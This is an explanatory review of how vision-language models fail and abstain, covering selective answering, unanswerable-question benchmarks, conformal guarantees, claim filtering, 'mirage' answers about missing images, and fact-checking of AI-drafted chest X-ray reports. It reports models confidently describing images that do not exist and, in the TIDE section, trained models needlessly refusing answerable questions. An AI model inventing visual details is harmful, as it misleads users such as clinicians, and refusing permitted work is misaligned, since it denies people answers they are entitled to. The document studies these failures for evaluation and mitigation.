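In one example, BLIP-2 generated the answer that a bus matched the colours of the British flag. When it was asked for the colour of the bus, its output was "yellow and blue", so the system declined to answer. The table gives the results on A-OKVQA, with recalibrated confidence for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

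| VLM | Error limit | Threshold: errors | Threshold: coverage | ReCoVERR: errors | ReCoVERR: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 23.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 11.8% | 38.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 8.2% | 25.1% | 11.3% | 45.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 20% | 11.9% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 36.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 17.5% | 56.6% | 18.6% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 16.5% | 59.3% | 19.5% | 72.7% |

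ReCoVERR answered many more questions than the plain threshold and stayed within the 20% error limit, but it exceeded the 10% limit with all three VLMs. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 at the 10% limit imply that about 15% of the extra answers were wrong. A looser threshold would also have given some of the extra coverage, since the plain threshold made fewer errors than the limit allowed.

When Srinivasan and colleagues applied the settings from A-OKVQA to OK-VQA, the error rate exceeded the 20% limit, reaching 25.7% for BLIP-2 and 22.8% for InstructBLIP. The method also depends on the VLM being right when it is confident, because the VLM supplies most of the evidence about its own answer. When the researchers accepted evidence with a confidence of only 0.5, BLIP-2's error rate on A-OKVQA rose from 16.1% to 28.4%.

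### Questions that have no answer

Declining is the only correct response to some questions, such as one about the colour of an umbrella in a photograph without an umbrella. *UNK-VQA* (2023) builds a set of such questions by altering existing image-question pairs, because people who write unanswerable questions from scratch tend to ask about something irrelevant to the image, which is easy to spot.

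Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD from the multiple-choice questions in MMBench. It has 2,095 questions of three kinds:

- **Absent answer (820 questions).** The right option is missing, but the others still relate to the question.
- **Incompatible answers (919 questions).** The options come from a different question.
- **Incompatible image (356 questions).** The question comes from a different image.

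A model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the altered version. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero. The table gives this score for absent answers under three prompts: the plain question, the question with an added "None of the above" option, and the question with an instruction that allows the model to reject every option.

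| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Plain question | Added option | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never declined to answer unless the prompt included that option. Adding the option helped LLaVA-1.5 but lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score by 23 points, so no single prompt suited every model.

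These models date from 2023 and early 2024. A related test, *VB* (March 2026), covers newer ones with questions about visibility and perspective in images. Of the 300 main questions, GPT-5 declined 78, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14. Declining earns partial credit, but GPT-5 doesn't seem to have gained from declining more often, since it scored 0.625 overall against Gemini's 0.727.

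*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticizes many earlier tests for offering "unanswerable" as an option, which measures whether a model can recognize the problem when prompted, not whether it declines on its own. MM-UPD avoids this in its plain questions, but not in those with an added option. The paper also criticizes some tests for revealing which questions are unanswerable. TUBench, for example, makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that saw only the image identified the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy.

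Developers can also change the VLM so that it declines more appropriately. *CLIP-UP* (2025) adds a component based on a CLIP-type model to VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5, which lets them withhold answers to unanswerable questions. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, instead alter the VLM's hidden states as it reads the prompt. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features from a long learned list. Their method has three steps:

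1. They run the VLM on answerable and unanswerable questions, and keep the unanswerable ones it correctly declines and the answerable ones it gets right.
2. They find the features that are most active in each group.
3. When the VLM reads a new prompt, the software strengthens the top three "decline" features and weakens the top three "answer" features. The change is larger if the prompt already activates the "decline" features.

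On LLaVA-1.6, this gave a better balance between answering and declining on UNK-VQA than thresholds on token probabilities, stated confidence or semantic entropy. On MM-UPD, it helped most when the image or the options didn't match the question, while uncertainty thresholds remained competitive when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal covers every reason to decline.

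### Split conformal prediction

A threshold tuned on one set of questions carries no guarantee for the next one. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee, on the condition that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. For a CLIP classifier that sorts photographs of birds, with a 10% limit on errors, the procedure is:

1. Collect 100 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
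2. Score each photograph as one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its true label.
3. Sort the scores. Multiply 100 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90.9, and round up to 91. The 91st smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.88, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.12. A photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for "sparrow", 0.22 for "finch" and 0.08 for "wren" gets the list "sparrow, finch". A clearer photograph with a probability of 0.97 for "sparrow" gets only "sparrow".

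The guarantee follows from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th score would give only 89.1%. With n labelled cases and an error limit of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(true label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

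The limit on the error rate holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces long lists. The same steps work for a VLM that answers multiple-choice questions. A system could answer when the list has one option and decline when it has several, but the limit would then apply to the lists, not to the answers the system gives.

With a CLIP classifier, the temperature affects the length of the lists but not the guarantee, as long as it is the same for the labelled and new images. The guarantee does not cover a photograph of a tree when every label is a bird, because the list cannot include the true label. It also does not carry over from the classes used for prompt tuning to new classes, where tuned CLIP models tend to be more overconfident.

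The guarantee holds on average over all cases, not for each one. If nine in ten photographs show common birds and the rest show rare ones, the lists could omit the true label for 2% of the common birds and 82% of the rare ones and still meet the 10% limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled cases. With one particular set of 100, the share of lists that include the true label is typically within about three points of 90%.

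### Removing claims from long answers

Listing possible answers isn't practical for captions, since an image has too many acceptable descriptions. ConfLVLM, the method in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), instead splits a description into claims, scores each claim against the image and removes those that score at or below a threshold.

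To set the threshold, the software finds, for each labelled description, the lowest value that would remove every false claim. Suppose a description makes four claims with the following CLIP similarity scores.

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a bench | 0.30 | yes |
| A dog lies beside him | 0.27 | no |
| The bench is wooden | 0.24 | yes |
| There are trees behind him | 0.20 | yes |

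Removing the false claim about the dog requires a threshold of 0.27, which also removes the true claims about the bench's material and the trees. Each of 400 labelled descriptions has its own lowest threshold that removes every false claim. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the final threshold is the 361st smallest of these. On average, at least 90% of new descriptions will then contain no false claim. Developers can also allow a small amount of error per description, counting an invented object as 3 and any other mistake as 1.

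Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 MSCOCO images, with GPT-4o labelling the claims, and on chest X-ray reports and scanned invoices. Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions contained an error. Filtering cut this to about 10% and removed 95.3% of the false claims. The paper's abstract gives 87.8% as the error rate of claims, but its results section gives it as the share of descriptions with an error.

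ConfLVLM's filter also removed roughly nine in ten of LLaVA-1.5's true claims. This estimate comes from the filter's F1 of 0.504 and the paper's results for random filtering, which imply that about a third of the model's claims were false. For GPT-4o-mini, which makes fewer errors, about 19 in 20 of the removed claims were true.

The guarantee ignores omissions and treats an empty description as free of errors. Even random scores would meet the limit by removing almost every claim, so the score determines how much useful text remains. Allowing some error also preserves more text. Three quarters of Llama 3.2's original descriptions made ten or more claims, and with an allowance of 3 the median description kept four.

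*IntroConformal* uses a different score, a yes-or-no version of P(True) for each claim. On MSCOCO, this score separated LLaVA-1.5's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.631 for CLIP similarity. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROCs were 0.699 and 0.516. The table compares this score with ConfLVLM, which uses CLIP similarity.

| VLM | Descriptions left empty: ConfLVLM | Descriptions left empty: yes-or-no | False claims removed: ConfLVLM | False claims removed: yes-or-no | Removed claims that were false: ConfLVLM | Removed claims that were false: yes-or-no |
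|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 65% | 23% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 51% | 13% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% | 95.9% | 85.2% | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 8.1% | 11.6% |

The yes-or-no score left far fewer descriptions empty, but most of the claims it removed were still true. With the two Qwen models, it also let more false claims through.

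The comparison is imperfect because the two methods limit different error rates. ConfLVLM limits the share of descriptions that contain any error, while *IntroConformal* limits the average share of remaining claims that are false. A description with one false claim in ten is a failure under ConfLVLM's rule but counts as only 0.1 under *IntroConformal*'s. For the first three VLMs in the table, the ConfLVLM figures match the ones Li and colleagues published under the stricter rule. On LLaVA-1.5 the improvement still looks real, because 91% of the descriptions filtered with the yes-or-no score had no errors, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM.

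*IntroConformal* also has a looser limit than its 10% target suggests. It chooses among up to 20,000 thresholds using the same 400 labelled descriptions, so some thresholds will look safe by luck. Correcting for this gives a limit of 17%, which holds with 90% probability:

0.10 + √(ln(20,000 / 0.1) / 800) − √(ln(1 / 0.1) / 800) = 0.10 + 0.124 − 0.054 = 0.170

The observed error rates were lower, at 3.6% to 6.5% for the yes-or-no score on MSCOCO.

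All these limits are relative to the labels, which GPT models produced. For the other two datasets in *IntroConformal*, a person reviewed 372 labels and agreed with 86% of them. Random labelling mistakes make the filter stricter. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels for LLaVA-1.5, the error rate stayed below the target, but the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 77%. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the threshold may let through the kinds of false claims that the labelling model tends to accept.

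## Is the error one of seeing or of language?

Declining to answer protects the user from an error but does not explain it, and researchers disagree about the usual cause. Some hold that VLMs see poorly, because the image encoder loses a detail or the model cannot recognize what the image shows. Others hold that the detail usually reaches the language model, which then follows its language prior anyway. If a VLM calls a purple banana yellow because the photograph is dark, a better photograph will help, but if it does so because bananas are usually yellow, developers have to change how the model weighs the image against its prior.

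### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The distinction between errors of seeing and errors of language looks similar to the older one between aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which lies in the model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) points to CertainlyUncertain, a benchmark by Chandu, Li and colleagues that covers both kinds of uncertainty and tests whether VLMs recognize which questions they can answer.

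The distinction between errors of seeing and errors of language doesn't correspond to the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A blurred sign causes aleatoric uncertainty and a moth species missing from the training data causes epistemic uncertainty, but both are problems of seeing. The wording of a question can also cause aleatoric uncertainty, as when someone asks "How old is she?" about a photograph of two women. A model may show no uncertainty when a language prior causes its error, because a strong prior makes it confident.

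### Five tests of one wrong answer

Suppose a VLM answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a purple banana in a photograph. Researchers can look for the cause in several ways.

| Test | Result that suggests a prior | Result that suggests poor seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | "yellow" | no answer, or another colour |
| Use a clearer photograph | "yellow" | "purple" |
| Ask about "the object" instead of "the banana" | "purple" | "yellow" |
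| Describe the purple banana in words | "yellow" | "purple" |
| Train a probe to read the colour from the visual tokens | the probe finds purple | the probe fails |

None of these tests alone settles the cause. Removing the image reveals the prior, but a model with that prior might still have misread a badly lit photograph. Asking about "the object" doesn't fully remove the prior, because the model may recognize the banana anyway. A successful probe shows that the visual tokens contain the colour, but the language model may not use it.

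### When the image and the text disagree

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, borrowed a method from the study of human perception. They gave six open VLMs two slightly conflicting clues about the position of a marker on a ruled line. One was an image of the marker, blurred and noisy to varying degrees, and the other a sentence that gave a range for its position. An ideal observer trusts each clue according to its typical error σ:

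weight of the image = (1 / σ²_image) ÷ (1 / σ²_image + 1 / σ²_text)

If the typical error is 0.10 for the image and 0.05 for the text, the image should get a weight of 0.2. With the marker at 0.40 in the image and 0.50 in the text, the best estimate is 0.48.

All six VLMs gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted its weight too little. For every increase of 0.10 in the ideal weight, the weight they gave the image rose by between 0.01 (Phi-4-multimodal) and 0.08 (Qwen3-VL-32B). Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, so a model with an average weight of 0.3 often copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest.

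Xie and Alanwar then recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple, and faded the whole image in steps. On the unfaded images, the models reported the new colour 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the banana in the question, instead of calling it "the object", lowered the probability of the new colour by 4 to 9 points. For objects without a typical colour, naming them had no effect or helped slightly. The prior therefore affected the answers, but too little to explain most of the wrong ones, unless the models also applied it to the unnamed banana.

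Fading made the prior stronger. In five of the six models, the drop was 6% to 12% of the probability for the unnamed object on the unfaded images and 10% to 36% at the fourth step of fading. A clearer photograph can therefore help even when the prior causes the error, so whether it helps is a poor test of the cause.

Some evidence for blaming the prior also comes from studies of the models' internals. In Xie and Alanwar's account, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that VLMs encode such images correctly but lose the colour when they resolve the conflict between image and prior. Lietzow and colleagues traced the override to a few attention heads in late layers.

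Evidence that the error is one of seeing can be found in questions that models answer well in text but badly in pictures. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models what happens before or after a given action in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the answer options were video frames instead of sentences. However, two of the three wrong options were reversed or shuffled frames, which require a finer sense of order than sentences do, so the visual version may simply be harder. Xuan and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it presents the same function as a graph and as a formula.

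### An attribution tree for knowledge questions

Vo and colleagues combined several of these tests into a tree that assigns a cause to each wrong answer. Their questions require both recognition and knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. The labels come from four checks:

1. **Recognition.** They ask the VLM whether the image shows the correct entity, and then ask the same about three random entities of the same type. The VLM must say yes to the correct name and no to the other three.
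2. **Visual evidence.** They take images that the VLM recognized and add more and more blur, noise, compression and down-sampling. If recognition fails, they keep the first damaged image as a "visual-evidence failure". Undamaged images that the VLM did not recognize are "unknown entities".
3. **Answer success.** For recognized entities, they check whether the VLM answered the original question correctly.
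4. **Factual access.** If it did not, they name the entity in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" If the VLM now answers correctly, the error is an "unrecallable fact". If not, it is an "unknown fact".

In one example, a VLM mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing, an error that counts as an unknown entity. In another, it recognized a Pale Tussock Moth but said the species was native to the East Coast of North America, when it comes from Asia and Europe.

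The tests covered Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings (the PopVQA set) and 2,116 about plants and animals (from iNaturalist). The table gives the range across the four models and leaves out the damaged images.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2% to 22.7% | 6.4% to 26.4% |
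| Unknown fact | 36.8% to 37.7% | 50.7% to 63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4% to 21.0% | 13.0% to 21.3% |
| Correct answer | at most 34.9% | at most 20.8% |

The most common failure on these questions was missing knowledge, rather than poor seeing or an overridden image. Some facts are instead unrecallable, meaning that the model recognizes the entity and has the fact but doesn't connect them. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies concluding that VLMs recognize the entity too late in their layers to look up what they know about it.

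The labels depend on how the checks work. A VLM that says yes to every name fails the recognition check, even if it can see the entity. The researchers also removed every question that any of the four VLMs answered correctly with a white canvas in place of the image. This lowers the success rates and excludes cases where a prior leads to the right answer. They describe the labels as diagnostic, not as proof of cause.

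### Predicting the cause before the model answers

For each of the four checks, Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the VLM's hidden states from before it starts its answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, where the score for random guessing depends on how common each outcome is. The table gives the averages over the four VLMs.

| Decision | Last image token | Last eight prompt tokens | Best uncertainty score from the answer | Guessing |
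|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the VLM recognize the entity? | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| Is the image damaged or the entity unknown? | 0.970 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.314 |
| Will the answer be correct? | 0.360 | 0.627 | 0.314 | 0.296 |
| Is the fact unrecallable or unknown? | 0.332 | 0.523 | 0.524 | 0.498 |

The image token was most informative about recognition, and the end of the prompt about the answer. A probe could reach the 0.970 score just by detecting artificial blur or noise, because every "damaged" example had it and every "unknown" example was clean.

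The guessing levels in the second and fourth rows may also be swapped. The researchers balanced the damaged and unknown images, so guessing should score about 0.5 in the second row, not 0.314. Unrecallable facts made up roughly a third or less of the factual failures, so guessing should score about 0.3 in the fourth row, not 0.498. If the values are swapped, the prompt tokens carry a clear signal about factual access, not the weak one that Vo and colleagues report.

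They then used the probes to choose a remedy, which GPT-5 carried out. For a damaged image, GPT-5 generated a repaired one. For an unknown entity, it named and described the entity. For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name the VLM had given. For an unknown fact, it supplied short factual evidence. The original VLM then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist and from 31.5% to 62.3% for Qwen2.5-VL on PopVQA.

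Most of the gain usually came from unknown facts, where GPT-5's evidence may contain the answer. The comparison is between routed help and no help, so it doesn't show how much the routing adds over giving every question the same help, or over letting GPT-5 answer.

### Answers about images that do not exist

Tests without an image give striking evidence for language priors. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted an answer as a mirage only if it described the missing image without any sign of doubt. The models described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the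 time.

The answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. Asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the rate back to a similar level.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, but this figure is not corrected for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions they used were all yes-or-no, so a model that gets 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

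Mirages show that a model can produce a fluent visual description from text alone, but they don't show that it ignores an image when it has one. A better test of that uses only questions that none of the models could answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark.

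| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, remaining questions | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 67.1% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 41.1% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 15.4% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Both models clearly used the images on MMMU-Pro, but on MicroVQA they did about as well as guessing among five options. Removing questions also makes the remaining set harder, because it keeps those where the models' priors point to a wrong option, so the drop in accuracy understates how much the models see.

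GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it responds as if an image were present. The extra instruction may simply have made it more cautious, and they say they did not identify the mechanism.

### Detecting mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages inside two open VLMs while the image was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same reply without the image, and not mirage-like if it instead said it needed to see one. To stop the probes from relying on topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and they took one answer of each kind from every question whose versions produced both on the same image. Linear probes on the main hidden states were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared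 with 45% to 67% for a classifier given only the reply's text.

Probes on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. This is partly to be expected, because the label comes from comparing the two replies. The researchers found no mirage signal in the image encoder or the connector. But each pair of reworded questions used the same image, so an encoder that processes only the image would have the same output for both and couldn't separate them.

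Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another in which it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues to the answers. They call the proposal a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the internal states to see whether the answers change.

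Another approach checks whether the image suits the question before the VLM answers. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a frozen CLIP-type model. At each layer of its image encoder, the software compares the question with the image patches and averages the ten best matches. If "early" and "late" are the averages over the first and second halves of the layers, the score is:

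score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × (late − early) + 0.10 × slope across layers

The study tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 inputs, three quarters of which had a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image. The table gives mirages as a share of all inputs, so the highest possible rate is 75%.

| VLM | No check | VLM classifies the image first | CLIP check alone | Combined detector |
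|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.6% | 9.9% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 74.7% | 59.6% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

When asked, the stronger VLMs could usually tell that the image was wrong, but otherwise they answered anyway. This suggests that the problem is more one of behaviour than of seeing, although the first column probably overstates the gap. It comes from a judge that checks only the reply for doubt, so it can count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage.

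The CLIP check had an AUROC of 0.880 for separating matching images from all the others. Semantic entropy reached only 0.606 on a smaller set, which fits with models giving confident answers about missing images. The final similarity from SigLIP, a newer CLIP-type model, reached 0.908, higher than the layer-by-layer score. On chest X-rays, the layer-by-layer score was no better than guessing (0.497) when the wrong image was another chest X-ray.

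### Training a VLM to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the way developers train VLMs. Standard training rewards a model for predicting the right answer. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the most that a model can gain by using the image is:

gain = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, so the gain is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half of the training answers are "yes", using the image lowers the average loss by 0.69 nats. If 99% are "yes", it lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats, so a model that ignores images has almost as low a loss. Standard training also never includes missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to decline to answer in those cases.

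The paper's method, TIDE, first trains the connector to match each question with its correct image over four wrong ones. It then trains the language model on each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, with a refusal as the target for the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten VLMs, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% on 1,000 held-out questions. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs.

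| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image: needless refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Mirages remain common when detecting the mismatch requires close inspection of the image. A side effect is needless refusals, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs. In one run on InternVL3-8B, the needless refusal rate reached 44.3%, and accuracy on correct images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

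In further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77.3%, while training with all four kinds of image reduced it to 6.1%. Training only on valid images raised the rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, possibly because the model learned to give short answers without comment. An instruction to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9% without any training, so this may explain most of the increase that seems to come from ordinary training.

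Filtering the untrained model's answers with SigLIP similarity gave the same mirage rate as TIDE, 6.0%, with slightly fewer needless refusals, but TIDE kept more correct answers on valid images (45.4% compared with 38.4%). TIDE taught the model to decline when the image is missing or wrong, but did little to improve how it reads images that are present. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about such images, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

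## Detecting false findings in AI-written radiology reports

Several VLMs can draft a report from a chest X-ray. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes et al., 2025) suggests using such drafts in emergency rooms when no radiologist is immediately available. Errors in these drafts are hard to detect because the reports are long and much of their wording is standard, and an error can lead to needless treatment or a missed disease. Researchers have tested most of the approaches described so far on such drafts.

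### Kinds of error in a report

*UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the six types of error that GREEN, a language model trained to grade radiology reports, checks for. Four are false statements: an invented finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, and a comparison that the radiologist's report doesn't make. VLMs learn from reports by radiologists who had earlier scans, so a VLM may write "the effusion has grown" about a patient's first X-ray. The other two types are omissions, of a finding or of a change since an earlier scan. The made-up draft below contains five errors.

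| Draft | X-ray | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a nodule in the left lung." | no nodule | invented finding |
| "There is a small right pleural effusion." | effusion on the left | wrong location |
| "The heart is severely enlarged." | mildly enlarged | wrong severity |
| "The effusion has grown." | no earlier scan | invented comparison |
| "The bones are normal." | broken rib | missed finding |

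A detector could flag the last sentence because it is false, but it would have nothing to flag if the draft didn't mention the bones.

### Grading drafts against radiologists' reports

Researchers usually grade an AI-written report against the one a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. BLEU counts shared phrases. CheXbert, a text classifier, reduces each report to 14 labels such as "edema", and RadGraph extracts findings and the relations between them. Other studies have a language model judge whether the radiologist's report supports each sentence of the AI-written one.

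These comparisons assume that the radiologist's report is correct and complete. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) notes that a report may omit a visible finding and that the software may miss unusual wording. It therefore calls such mismatches "automated report-label discordance", not hallucinations.

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), one VLM wrote ten draft reports for each of 97 chest X-ray studies, and radiologists compared the 970 drafts with the images. They accepted a draft if it was right about every finding they judged clinically relevant, and 39.4% passed. They also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. The table gives the correlation between their judgments and some of the automatic scores.

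| Score | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | language model that counts clinically significant errors | 0.70 |
| RadCliQ | combination of several scores | 0.48 |
| RadGraph | overlap of findings and relations | 0.37 |
| BLEU | shared phrases | 0.27 |
| CheXbert | overlap of positive labels | −0.13 |

The CheXbert correlation is within the margin of error of zero, so the labels did not help predict which drafts radiologists would accept. All the correlations use the average over each study's ten drafts, so GREEN's 0.70 shows that it can identify the X-rays the VLM handles badly, but not that it can pick the best of the ten drafts. The 97 studies were the ones the radiologists finished in the time they had, not a random sample.

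*HalluCXR* (2026) also grades severity, from 1 for an error without clinical impact to 3 for one that leads to wrong treatment or a missed finding. Its language-model judge came within one level of human ratings in 97.1% of cases, but on a three-level scale this measure counts only a 1 against a 3 as disagreement. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.959 for automatic detection, but the check included only four true negatives, so it gives little evidence about false alarms.

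### RadFlag: support from other drafts

In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) adapted repeated sampling to reports:

1. The VLM writes one draft at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one.
2. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first draft, fully or partly.
3. The software flags a sentence if the count is below a threshold chosen on 300 labelled reports. The threshold was six for a VLM called MedVersa and four for another called RaDialog.
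4. It flags the whole draft if enough of its sentences have flags, for example two.

Unlike semantic entropy, this count applies to the statement in the draft.

MedVersa wrote 1,428 sentences about 208 test X-rays, and 522 of them (37%) were false when compared with the radiologists' reports. RadFlag flagged 201 sentences, of which 147 were false, a precision of 73%, but it caught only 28% of the false sentences. On RaDialog's reports, its precision was 71% and it caught 24% of the false sentences. MedVersa drafts with fewer than two flags still contained 1.9 false sentences on average, compared with 4.2 in drafts with two or more.

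RadFlag's threshold is meant to keep the share of true sentences it flags below 5%, but the formula averages over all sentences, not just the true ones. For MedVersa, flagged true sentences made up 3.8% of all sentences but 6.0% of true ones, which is above the limit.

The results also varied by topic. The counts below correct two column headings that the paper seems to have swapped, since the counts match its totals only with this correction.

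| Topic | Sentences | False | False and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices | 183 | 141 (77%) | 54 |
| Heart and major vessels | 364 | 134 (37%) | 34 |
| Lungs | 325 | 123 (38%) | 24 |
| Pleura (lining of the lungs) | 406 | 72 (18%) | 9 |
| Bones | 61 | 11 (18%) | 7 |
| Other | 89 | 41 (46%) | 19 |

RadFlag caught only 9 of the 72 false sentences about the pleura, a topic that includes pneumothorax (a potentially dangerous leak of air around the lung). One likely reason is that GPT-4 is instructed to count a normal finding such as "There is no pneumothorax" as supported by any draft that doesn't mention a pneumothorax, because radiologists often leave normal findings out. A VLM that overlooks a pneumothorax will probably overlook it in most of the ten other drafts too, so its false sentence gets nearly full support. Standard phrases also make the drafts agree even when none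 of them reflects the image.

The differences between topics also make AUROC hard to interpret. A rule that ranked sentences only by topic, from devices as the most suspect to the pleura as the least, without using the X-ray, would have an AUROC of about 0.70 based on the counts in the table.

GPT-4 also produced the labels. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences, and clinicians accepted 42 of the 221 sentences it marked as unsupported. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 for both the method and the grading could inflate their results. They also chose reports with few or no references to earlier scans, so their test barely covers invented comparisons.

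### ReXTrust: a detector trained on MedVersa's hidden states

Hardy, Kim and colleagues (*ReXTrust*, 2024) trained a detector on the hidden states of MedVersa, the model that drafts the reports. The detector splits a draft into single claims and takes the states of each claim's tokens from layer 16. A small attention network then estimates the probability that the claim is false. They trained it on drafts for 231 patients and tested it on 58 others, with labels from GPT-4o. The table gives the AUROC on the test patients.

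| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| UNIHD, adapted to X-rays | 0.657 |
| Token entropy | 0.736 |
| RadFlag | 0.800 |
| ReXTrust without attention | 0.868 |
| ReXTrust | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust and RadFlag combined | 0.882 |

ReXTrust clearly beat RadFlag and needs no extra drafts. Its attention network raised the score by less than 0.01, so most of the signal is in the hidden states. Entropy scored 0.736, which is not far above what the topic rule would get on MedVersa's sentences in the RadFlag test.

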